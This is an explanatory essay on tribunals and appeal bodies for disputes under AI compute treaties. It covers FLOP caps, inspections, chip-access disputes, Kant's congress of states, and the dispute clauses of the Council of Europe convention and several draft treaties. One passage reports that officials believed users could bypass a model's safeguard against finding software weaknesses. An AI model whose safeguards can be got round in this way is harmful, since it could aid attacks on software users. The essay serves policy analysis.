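# International courts and appeal bodies for disputes over AI and compute treaties

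## What would states disagree about under an AI or compute treaty?

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits, monitors or shares the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), or the training that developers do with it. Many supporters of such treaties fear that AI systems will become too powerful to control, and they doubt that one government would restrain its own companies while rivals carried on. The parties to a treaty (the states, or unions of states, that it binds) would eventually disagree about what the text means, who has broken it and who may buy chips. Governments can settle these disputes in many ways, from a conversation between two ministries to a permanent court with a right of appeal. Which method suits a compute treaty depends largely on what the dispute is about.

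No treaty limiting training or compute appears to be in force as of December 2026. As of September, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which concerns human rights and democracy rather than chips, had one of the five ratifications it needs (Portfolio, 2026, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*). The United States and China have agreed to hold talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their presidents also reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but it does not appear in any written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so a tribunal would have no text to interpret.

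### Compute, FLOP and training runs

Compute is computing power. For AI, it comes mostly from specialised chips that companies house by the thousand in data centres. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a three followed by 24 zeros.

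*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also require every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared. The H100 is an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a laboratory could hardly break the ban with an undeclared cluster.

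Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas computing operations are relatively easy to define and count. Chips also suit a treaty because they are expensive and come through a narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, since a determined state could spread one training run across many small sites.

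A numerical cap also has a legal advantage, because it leaves less room to argue about what words mean. The United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, so they didn't have to define a "large" explosion. But a FLOP limit is only a proxy for danger, and it gets worse each year because better algorithms let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model. The drafters therefore let officials change the limit, and states can dispute each change too.

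### Whether a training run broke the limit

States can disagree about what the treaty means, what happened, or a choice that the text leaves to governments. Most disputes over AI would involve all three. Judges are trained to interpret texts, and they can find facts if they have access to documents and experts. They are badly placed to make political choices, because no rule gives the right answer, but they can check that whoever made the choice had the power to make it and followed the procedure.

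The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for "post-training", defined as any training that follows a model's first, general round. Suppose that a party trains a new model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP after the treaty takes effect, then refines it with another 2 × 10²³. The total is within the first limit, but the refinement exceeds the second and so breaches the treaty as worded. In their commentary, however, the drafters explain that they meant the lower limit for models that existed before the treaty. A rival government would rely on the article and the accused government on the commentary. The definitions also do not settle whether five successive refinements of 9 × 10²² FLOP count as one run or five.

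Courts routinely handle arguments of this kind. Under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, judges start with the wording, its context and the treaty's purpose, and turn to the drafting history if the meaning is still unclear.

The states could also disagree about how many operations were used. The accused state might say that the refinement took only 8 × 10²² FLOP, and the judges could not tell from the finished model whether this was true. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors re-run a sample of the work, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal run. The re-runs need a computing site that both states trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to arrange. A tribunal could appoint experts and decide which side has to prove what, but it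 could not produce missing records.

Disputes over exemptions would have a political element. Under the draft, an international technical body may permit runs above the limit for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other uses that its director-general considers safe, but the United States or China may veto the permission. If China vetoed a large medical run in Europe, a court could review whether the veto was valid, but it would have no legal standard for deciding whether the medicine was worth the risk.

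### Whether a state was wrongly denied chips or models

Disputes over access are likely because few countries have much compute. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) puts the US share at more than two-thirds. On either figure, most governments that want advanced AI for their hospitals or armies depend on equipment that is in the United States and subject to its law.

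In June 2026, the US government showed what that dependence can mean when it ordered Anthropic, a US developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on a Tuesday, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, and the order came by Friday. It covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

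As Anthropic understood it, officials believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. No foreign government appears to have formally complained.

If a treaty promised its parties access to AI, a complaint would begin with what the promise meant. Scher and colleagues give sales of AI chips between parties a "presumption of approval", but they also require 14 days' notice and the technical body's consent for each transfer, and they list no grounds on which that body may refuse. A state that had paid for chips and was then refused them could ask a tribunal what the presumption entitled it to. Whether the promise covered finished models as well as chips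 would also depend on its wording.

The facts would be harder to establish. Judges could hear from engineers about how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was, but only if Washington produced its evidence, and it had not given the details even to Anthropic. The dispute would also involve a political judgment about how much risk a government should accept for the sake of foreign users. States usually protect that judgment with a security exception, which lets a party depart from its treaty duties when its essential security is at stake. A tribunal can review whether the government used the exception in good faith, but it will be reluctant to tell a government that a threat is too small to matter.

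### Whether a party declared, inspected and reported as it promised

Most of the day-to-day work under a compute treaty would be paperwork and site visits. Under the same draft, each party must register its larger chip clusters within 120 days, listing the location, number and type of chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. It must report any training run above 10²² FLOP beforehand and show inspectors the code and data. It must also open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection requested by another party.

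Nuclear inspectors have already faced a dispute over using intelligence from member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, relied on such intelligence when it demanded a special inspection over plutonium that North Korea had not declared. North Korea later left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

An AI dispute might concern a military data centre with 200 advanced chips that its government left off the register, arguing that the army uses them to forecast the weather. The draft covers hardware that an operator could "effectively" repurpose for AI, so lawyers would dispute what that word means. They would also dispute how far the army may restrict visitors, since the draft allows less extensive physical access at sensitive sites without saying how much less. Inspectors could count the chips in an afternoon, but finding out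 how the chips had been used over the past year would take longer and might be impossible.

The draft also leaves the decision to send inspectors to a political body. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Judges are probably best placed to rule on duties to declare and report. It is fairly easy to prove that a state failed to keep a register or refused to admit inspectors, even when nobody can show what happened inside the facility. If the treaty makes the refusal itself a breach, the tribunal need not find out whether a secret training run took place. This also makes the remedy weaker, because a ruling that the state should have admitted inspectors does not establish what it was hiding.

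### From negotiation to an appeal body

International lawyers distinguish between binding and enforceable rulings. A ruling is binding if the losing state has a legal duty to obey it, and enforceable if someone can make the state obey or at least penalize it for disobeying. Domestic courts have bailiffs and police to enforce their rulings, but the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' standing court in The Hague, has neither. The UN Charter obliges members to comply with the court's judgments in cases to which they are parties, and if the loser refuses, the winner may turn to the Security Council. The United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto Council action. A judgment against either would therefore be legally binding, but the Council could enforce it only if that state chose not to use its veto.

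The methods below run roughly from those that leave the quarrelling states in control to those that take the decision away from them.

| Method | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The states in dispute | Only if they make a binding agreement | Each state, by withholding its side of the bargain |
| Mediation | The same states, with a go-between who may suggest terms | Only if they accept the terms in a binding agreement | As for negotiation |
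| Inspection | Inspectors, on the facts alone | The duty to admit them binds; their findings usually do not | Other parties or a council, by acting on the findings |
| Political council | Member governments, by vote or consensus | Only as far as the treaty provides | Members, through sanctions or loss of access |
| Arbitral tribunal | A panel for one case, whose members the parties usually choose | Yes, for the parties to the case | National courts for many money awards; otherwise mainly the winning state |
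| Standing court | Permanent judges, in office before the case arises | Yes, for the parties to the case | The Security Council for the court in The Hague; elsewhere, whatever the treaty provides |
| Appeal body | A second set of judges, who can correct or overturn the first ruling | Yes, if the treaty makes the final ruling binding | As for the ruling under appeal |

One treaty can combine several ways of settling disputes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, a state must answer a request for clarification within ten days. The convention's executive council may then offer to act as a go-between or urge the two sides to choose a procedure, and it can take grave cases to the United Nations. The convention also encourages states to refer suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues' proposal shortens the deadline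 for clarification to five days, leaves the remaining steps to its own council, and gives no role to a court.

A dispute over chips is already in arbitration, although not under an AI treaty. Turner reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch semiconductor manufacturer is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty, after the Dutch government intervened on grounds of national security. If the company wins, the award would be unusually easy to enforce, because courts in many countries can seize a state's commercial property to pay it. Foreign courts have no similar way to enforce an order to stop a training run or admit inspectors. Such an order would take effect only if the losing government complied, either willingly or under pressure from other governments.

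Speed also matters. States need time to choose arbitrators. A standing court already has judges, but it may take years to decide a contested case, and an appeal adds more time. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days because they want parties to wait for a ruling before acting against a suspected violator, though they concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting first if it thinks its security requires it. A slower court would need the power to order a pause in training before it had decided who was right.

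## What did Kant propose, and does it include a court?

Immanuel Kant published his plan for ending war, *Toward Perpetual Peace*, in 1795 and laid it out like a treaty of the period. Six preliminary articles set rules for rulers while wars are still possible, and three definitive articles set out what would make peace last: every state should have a republican constitution, the states should join a federation, and no country should treat peaceful foreign visitors as enemies. According to Caranti's *The Kantian Federation*, the proposal for a federation inspired both the League of Nations and the United Nations. The proposal doesn't mention a court, but Kant added something close to one in 1797, in a few paragraphs of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and left most of the details open.

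### The argument of 1795

Kant starts with people who live near each other without a government, which philosophers call the state of nature. He considers this a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because nobody can be sure that their neighbours will not attack. A man who obeys no law threatens his neighbours just by living near them, so they may insist that he either join them under a common law or move away. States are in much the same position, because they have laws at home but share no authority that could hold them to a promise.

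Kant argues that war cannot settle disputes between states, because winning does not show who was right. Where no higher court exists, he says, neither side can be called wrong in law, since that would take a judge's ruling. Nor may a state go to war to punish another, because no state has authority over another. A peace treaty ends one war, but each government remains the judge of its own case and can soon find a pretext for a new one.

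Kant was scornful of Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, the jurists whom governments quoted to justify going to war. He argued that their legal codes had no force over states, because states have no common superior, and he knew of no government that had called off a war because of their arguments. But he thought rulers would not quote these jurists at all if they cared nothing for law.

Kant concludes that reason condemns war as a way of settling rights and makes peace a duty. States should therefore give up their lawless freedom and accept enforceable public laws, as individuals do when they form a state. Their union would eventually include every people on earth. He calls this a state of peoples or a world republic.

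Kant writes that states do not want a world republic because of how they understand international law, and so they reject in practice what is correct in theory. If all is not to be lost, a "negative surrogate" has to take its place, in the form of a lasting and growing federation that prevents war. The federation would have no power over its members and would only protect the freedom of each. Kant hoped it would form around a powerful people that had made itself a republic. According to Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, he meant France. He warned that war could still break out again at any time.

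Kant's German word for the union, *Bund*, can mean either a loose league or a union with power over its members. The surrounding text makes it fairly clear that in 1795 he meant a federation of states that keep their sovereignty. It is less clear why he was content with that. He had spent much of an earlier essay attacking people who reduced a duty to what seemed practical, and many readers think he reduced one himself here.

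### From a union with force to a congress that members may leave

Kant had earlier wanted a stronger union. He knew the work of the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer who had proposed early in the eighteenth century that Europe's Christian rulers form a federation with a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and an army to back it up. In "Idea for a Universal History" (1784), Kant called for a federation nearly as strong, in which even the smallest state could expect security and rights "from a united power" and from decisions made under common laws.

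Kleingeld takes this to mean a federation that could coerce its members, as a government coerces its citizens. Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, argues instead that Kant had a voluntary union in mind from the start. The ambiguity of *Bund* makes Katz's reading possible, but the words "united power" are hard to reconcile with a body that can only advise.

"Theory and Practice" (1793) falls somewhere in between. Kant still wanted public laws backed by power, to which every state would have to submit. But he had begun to worry that a world under a single head would end in a terrible despotism, so he allowed for a federation under jointly agreed law as an alternative. In 1784 he had thought that no state could perfect its constitution until relations between states were lawful. In 1793 he thought that peace would have to wait for better constitutions, and by 1795 he held that each depended on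 the other.

Kant describes an institution most clearly in the "Doctrine of Right", the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, this part was published separately in February 1797 and contains almost everything he wrote on directly political subjects. In section 61, Kant describes a "permanent congress of states" that any neighbouring state may join and that its members can dissolve at any time. He contrasts it with the United States of America, whose members had bound themselves under a constitution and could not simply leave.

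Kant cites an assembly in The Hague as a precedent. He writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century, ministers from most of Europe's royal courts and even its smallest republics took their complaints about each other's hostilities there and treated Europe as a whole as their arbiter. He thought states could settle their disputes as if by a lawsuit, instead of by war, only through a congress of this kind.

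### Is the congress a court?

Kant's proposal has some of the features of a court. A state with a grievance could present it in a permanent forum, before governments not involved in the dispute. Caranti describes the benefit as a hearing by "something like a third, independent party", and notes that the philosopher Arthur Ripstein sees the forum as a court that partly brings states out of the state of nature. This fits Kant's 1795 argument that states most obviously lack a judge.

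But Kant does not say who the judges would be. The ministers at the congress might vote on each complaint themselves, which would make the congress a political council, or they might appoint arbitrators. Nor does he say whether a state would have to answer a complaint against it or whether the decision would bind the loser. He mentions no sanctions, and a member that expected to lose could leave. In 1800 Friedrich Gentz, a political writer who had studied under Kant, complained about the missing detail. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), defends Kant on most points but finds it hard to disagree with Gentz on this one.

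The lack of force is a bigger problem for Kant than for most writers, because he defines law in terms of force. *The Science of Right*, the English translation of his "Doctrine of Right", argues that every right comes with an authority to compel. A wrong interferes with someone's freedom, and force that stops the wrong only removes the interference. A creditor's right to repayment therefore means that somebody may make the debtor pay, not that the creditor may appeal to the debtor's conscience.

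By that definition, a state that won its case before the congress would have less than a full right. Kant accepted this, writing that all of states' rights under international law are only "provisional" until states form a union like the one that turns a people into a state. The winner would be in roughly the same position as a state with an International Court of Justice judgment against a permanent member of the Security Council.

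### Why not a world republic?

Kant gives several reasons for hesitating over a world republic, even though it looks like the obvious answer if rights need enforcement. One is that a state consists of a superior who makes the laws and subjects who obey them. If many peoples lived under one lawmaker, they would be one people, and there would be no separate states left for international law to govern. Critics have often read this as a claim that a state made up of states is self-contradictory, and have replied that states can hand over some powers and keep the rest.

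Kleingeld thinks they have misread him. In her view, the contradiction is only between a single world state and the starting point of international law, which is that several states exist. She is probably right. If the idea had made no sense, Kant would not have needed further argument against it, and he could hardly have written that reason demands it.

Kant also argued that laws lose their force as a territory grows, and that a government ruling the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Thorpe (2019), in *Kant on the 'Guarantee of Perpetual Peace'*, takes this passage as evidence that Kant considered a world state undesirable as well as unachievable. Thorpe also doubts some of Kant's assumptions, because distance matters less now that messages arrive instantly, and the United States and India suggest that a large republic can hold together without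 a single religion or, in India's case, a single language.

The passage, though, describes only what happens when one power outgrows its neighbours and absorbs them, which Kant calls a universal monarchy. He doesn't say that states which united by agreement and kept their own governments would meet the same fate. The *Metaphysics of Morals* supports Thorpe's reading better. There Kant writes that a union of states covering too much of the globe could not govern or protect all its members, while several smaller unions would be back in a state of war with each other. He therefore calls perpetual peace an unachievable idea, although he thinks states have a duty to keep moving towards it.

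Kant's strongest objection is to forcing states into a world republic. Individuals in the state of nature have no law, so forcing them into a state gives them law. But states already have laws at home, and Kant writes that they have "outgrown" being forced into a wider legal order on other people's terms. The strongest states would probably write those terms, and they might destroy freedoms that citizens of a weaker state had secured.

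Kleingeld argues that coercion would be wrong even if the new order were just. She compares it to a government that rescues a woman from a violent husband and then marries her to a better man without asking her. People can want to be rid of a tyrant without agreeing to join a particular union.

The danger is real, because some of Kant's critics have followed his comparison between people and states to its conclusion. Kleingeld quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who proposed in 1988 that the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on a world government and then compel everyone else to join. Such a union would depend on the weapons of a few members, and the citizens of the others would have no say in its laws.

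### A final aim or a first step?

Most scholars think the voluntary federation was Kant's final aim and that he rejected a world republic as either unrealistic or dangerous. Kleingeld argues that he wanted the federation as a first step and hoped its members would eventually choose to form a world republic with power to enforce its laws.

Both sides rely on the passage about the "negative surrogate". If Kant gave up the world republic because governments disliked it, he reduced a duty to suit the people who had to perform it. On Kleingeld's reading, nobody has the right to force a state into a union, so a world republic cannot begin until states are willing, and until then only a voluntary federation can hold back war. She points out that Kant never says states will always refuse. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte also understood the federation as an intermediate stage in his 1796 review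 of the essay.

Other passages show that Kant kept the stronger ideal. He hoped that relations between distant peoples would eventually come under public law and bring humanity closer to a "cosmopolitan constitution". He wrote that justice requires states to unite for the lawful settlement of their conflicts. He also described international rights as provisional, which makes little sense unless something could make them permanent.

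There is less evidence for how Kant thought states would reach a world republic. Kleingeld relies partly on a passage in which Kant expects the growth of culture to bring peoples closer together in their principles, and she thinks this agreement would prepare them to join such a republic voluntarily. But in the same passage Kant says that a balance between competing forces will maintain the peace, which sounds more like a world of separate states. He also gives no test for when the time for a world republic has come. In one set of lectures he guessed that it would take thousands of years.

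Caranti, who defends the voluntary federation, accepts that Kant always thought only a world republic could guarantee peace. He rejects many modern writers' suggestion that states could build one by handing over a few powers at a time. A state can share control over some things, he argues, but if it gives up the exclusive power to decide when to use force against outsiders, it is no longer sovereign. The member states would then have to dissolve themselves, and Caranti cannot see how they could do so without violating the rights of citizens who had voted against it. Kleingeld faces the same difficulty because she insists on consent, and a majority vote to join still binds the people who voted no.

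On balance, the texts support Kleingeld's reading of what Kant thought ideal and the standard reading of what he told governments to build. For anyone designing a tribunal, the two readings differ mainly in ambition. If the voluntary federation is the final aim, the tribunal has to work without force permanently. If the federation is a first step, the treaty should also let members add powers later by consent.

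### Would a federation without force make any difference?

Gentz thought a free treaty between states could not keep the peace. States honour such a treaty, he wrote, only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and in that case they would be at peace anyway. The history of the League of Nations in the 1930s seems to support his view, since aggressive members left.

Kleingeld replies that a permanent congress gives states somewhere to take a quarrel before they fight over it. Without one, they have to find a mediator each time, and they may not look for one. She adds that a fair count would include the conflicts that mediation prevented or shortened, as well as the wars that voluntary bodies failed to stop. This is reasonable, but she does not do the count herself, and it would be difficult because prevented wars can't be observed.

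Gentz's argument also assumes that governments know from the start whether they want to break the treaty, but many disputes begin with an honest disagreement about what the treaty requires. Kant similarly argues that even good-natured individuals who love justice need a judge, because they will not always agree on what is just. In the earlier example, a government refines an AI model, believing that the lower training limit applies only to older models. If both sides are sincere, a ruling might be enough to end the dispute, but it would not stop a government that was training a model in secret.

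### Bentham's court and Kelsen's

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already proposed a common court that could not force states to obey it, in *A Plan for an Universal and Perpetual Peace*, written in the late 1780s and published posthumously in 1843. He argued that states might obey anyway, because when two governments each believe they are right, neither can give way without looking weak. A ruling would let the loser back down with its honour intact, even if the ruling was wrong.

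Bentham also proposed a congress that would publish its opinion throughout the territory of every member. It could eventually put a disobedient state under "the ban of Europe", and as a last resort the members might supply troops. He expected a free press to make troops unnecessary, because citizens would read the decision and put pressure on their own government. This pressure gives the losing side a reason to comply that Kant's sketch lacks, but it works much less well where the government controls what people read.

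Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, wanted a far stronger court. In *Peace through Law* (1944), he argued that the League of Nations was wrong to put a political council at its centre. He proposed a new league built around a court with compulsory jurisdiction, so that any member could bring a case against another without needing its consent each time. The council would mainly carry out the court's decisions. Kelsen did not expect states to accept a world government or parliament any time soon, but he thought they might accept judges. He pointed out that early societies had courts long before they had legislatures.

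Kelsen also rejected the idea that some disputes are too political for a court. If no rule requires the defendant to do what the claimant wants, the judges can dismiss the claim, which decides the case by law. This is true, but if Kelsen's court upheld a Chinese veto of a medical training run in Europe, the Europeans would still think they had lost a useful medicine for no good reason, and would probably try to change the treaty or leave it.

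The more serious objection is that a court needs the trust it is supposed to create. A government will accept compulsory jurisdiction only if it expects the judges to be fair and the other members to obey them, but governments that trust each other that much have less need of a court. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had once criticised Kant for not going far enough, later raised a related doubt about world government. Kleingeld reports that he came to think political union depends on a sense of shared identity, which the world's population does not have.

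Kant might have replied that the trust can come later. He expected states to join the federation out of self-interest, because war was becoming ruinously expensive, and he thought that people who had lived in peace for a while would come to see it as right as well as useful. A court could likewise build trust over time by starting with low-stakes disputes, such as whether a register was filed on time. But Kant offers little evidence that getting used to obeying a court on small matters will lead a government to obey it on vital ones.

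### What a dispute body would need

Kant's complaint that each side in a war judges its own case still gives some guidance on how to design a body for treaty disputes. The most basic requirement is that no state should do this. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues does not fully meet this requirement, since the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own data centres. A body that met it would leave the accused state out of the decision, or give the decision to someone else.

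The rules also have to be definite enough for a judge to apply. Kant gives the example of a servant whose wages are due at the end of the year, by which time the coins have lost much of their value. In fairness he deserves more, but the contract doesn't provide for it, and a judge cannot award a sum on indefinite terms. A country refused AI chips under a "presumption of approval" could be in the same position. It might well have been treated unfairly, but a tribunal would struggle to decide what it was owed unless the treaty listed the grounds for refusal.

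Kant's congress is permanent, so a state that expects to lose cannot stall by arguing about who should hear the case. Under a compute treaty, such a delay could outlast the training run that caused the dispute.

Members must also join freely and in good faith. Consent means less when one side controls something the other badly needs. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity, and could probably get many countries to accept a tribunal by threatening to withhold chips. The strongest states would then still be setting the terms, though without the armed coercion Kant had in mind. The other countries' consent would be more convincing if they had a say in drafting the rules and choosing the judges.

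The first preliminary article in *Toward Perpetual Peace* declares a peace treaty invalid if a party signs it while secretly holding something back for a future war. Kleingeld notes that the treaty Prussia and France had just signed contained secret reservations of this kind. A government that joined a compute treaty while hiding a cluster of chips would be doing much the same. Kant objected just as strongly to spying, which he thought would carry over from war into peacetime and destroy trust between states. His objection is a problem for arms control, because inspectors often depend on intelligence to know where to look. A treaty could reduce this dependence by requiring states to open their sites to inspectors, though it is hard to believe that any major power would give up its spies.

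The freedom to leave is the hardest part of Kant's plan to apply. It protects consent, but a government ordered to stop a training run could withdraw from the treaty and carry on. Kant's congress has no remedy for this. Drafters could require a long notice period and keep the departing state bound by rulings on anything it did as a member. That would go further than Kant did in 1797, but states would still join voluntarily, knowing the condition before they signed.

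## What do AI treaties and draft treaties say about disputes?

Most people who have drafted AI treaties leave disputes to the member governments and hardly mention courts. The texts compared here are one finished convention, which is not yet in force, and four proposals, three of which are complete drafts. Neither the convention nor any of the three complete drafts gives a state the right to bring another state before independent judges.

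### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the other international instruments, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, as soft law, meaning they are not legally binding.

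The convention doesn't bind anyone yet either. It enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). The European Union (EU) ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

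The log of changes under the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* shows no other ratification through the end of June 2026, although Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed that year. Portfolio still counted only one ratification in September. The convention has a waiting period of at least three months, so even if four more signatories ratified on 15 January 2027, it would not take effect until 1 May.

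Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means, or how to apply it, must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They may also use the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member governments. Both sides must agree on the method, so if one state proposes arbitration, the other can decline. A government that refused even to talk would probably be in breach of Article 29, but the convention names no tribunal that could rule on the refusal. No party can therefore be compelled to accept a decision by anyone else.

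This matters because the parties' duties can differ. Each party can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The European Union chose direct application and will rely on its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in 2025. If both were bound and the Union thought Ukraine's measures too weak, the two would have to negotiate over what "appropriate" means unless Ukraine agreed to arbitration.

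The convention does provide for some supervision. A party must report to the Conference within its first two years and periodically after that. It must also set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance, though each government appoints its own reviewers.

The convention would cover few disputes over compute. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes nearly every training run. Eight of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* negotiated or signed the convention, but this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

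### A cap on compute, with a duty to consult

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, the same figure that Scher and colleagues later chose. The proposal's dispute clause is much like the Council of Europe's. Governments that disagree would have to consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, in accordance with Article 33 of the UN Charter, which mentions arbitration and courts but does not oblige states to use them.

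Miotti leaves enforcement to an international agency that the parties would negotiate after the treaty took effect. Until then, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year and report anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

A dispute could start over his definition of a FLOP, which counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train large models with shorter numbers, because chips process them faster. A government could train a model with 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers and argue that each counts as half an operation, which would put the run under the cap. A rival government would reply that each counts as a full operation, and the two could consult for years without resolving the question.

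Scher and colleagues avoid this argument by counting the total operations in the format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Preventing a dispute this way is much easier than settling it, but drafters can only do it for problems they foresee.

### The five-day procedure

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a fuller procedure in Article XI. Any party may raise a concern about how another is carrying out the agreement, even if the situation is merely ambiguous. Only governments can use this procedure, but an employee who knows about a hidden data centre can report it confidentially to the technical body that runs inspections and monitoring.

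The complaining state notifies the accused state, the executive council and the director-general, who heads the technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining state may ask the council to help with "adjudicating and clarifying the concern", and may request a challenge inspection at the same time. The council shares any relevant information it holds. It can also have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

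If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, restrict the state's AI work or make it give up hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include force.

The accused state has to meet deadlines, but the council has none. Suppose a government has hidden 1,000 H100 chips and starts an illegal run on the day another government complains. The drafters estimate that 16 such chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,000 would need about 12 days if they worked together without any loss of speed. The accused government could take five of those days to explain itself and one more to give access to the site, leaving the council six days to decide.

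With 100,000 chips, the run would take about three hours, well within the time allowed for acknowledging the complaint. But a data centre of that size would be hard to hide, and inspectors should already be watching it. The procedure is therefore best suited to small secret clusters, as long as the council acts quickly.

### When a council member is the accused

The United States and China are the council's first two members, and until others join, each can block findings that a state broke the rules, as well as inspections of its own territory. All of the council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and if there is none, "the proposed changes are not adopted". Scher and colleagues do not define "proactive", and the second phrase fits a change to the rules better than a finding that someone broke them, so a complaining state could argue that findings need only a majority. But a majority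 of a two-member council still requires both votes.

If Japan complained that satellite pictures showed an undeclared data centre in Nevada, the US government would receive the complaint, send its explanation and then sit as one of the two judges. It could block the inspection, the finding and every remedy. China could do the same for a data centre in Guizhou. If the data centre were in Brazil, the United States and China could together order Brazil to give up the chips, and Brazil would have no vote. The United States or China could also protect a friendly government by withholding its consent.

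A council of two rivals can judge a dispute between them fairly only if it brings in someone else, such as a neutral chair or a tribunal. If the council instead barred the accused state from voting, the accuser would decide its own complaint. For example, if the United States accused China, the United States would be the only one voting.

The draft treaty would let the United States and China monitor each other through their own verification programmes, and would require the technical body to share everything it learned with both. The US government might well know about a Chinese breach but would be unable to get a ruling on it.

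A closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its Article XI has the same deadlines and remedies, but the treaty's council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten for two-year terms. The council approves inspections and finds violations by majority vote, so no state has a veto.

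The accused state keeps its seat and its vote, but that vote would rarely matter. If a majority means more than half of the whole council, a complaint needs eight votes to pass, and voting no has the same effect as not voting. If it means more than half of the votes cast, the accused state can block the complaint only when the other members favour it by exactly one vote.

The draft treaty is unclear about how many votes are needed to approve an inspection. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which is eight of its 15 members. Article III requires just "a majority", with at least two-thirds of the council present, so six votes could be enough if only ten members attend. An accused government would insist on eight, and the council itself would have to decide whether that government was right. Six members could also prevent any decision by staying away, because the remaining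 nine would fall short of two-thirds.

A government's seat on the council is more useful to it than its vote. If it sits through the debate about its own data centre, it learns what the others suspect and perhaps how they found out. Under both drafts it has 24 hours to open the site after the council calls for an inspection, but the debate would already have warned it. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Officials are supposed to agree lists of names with each party, but neither draft sets how many names a state has to accept, so a government that lost the vote could still argue about which inspectors to admit.

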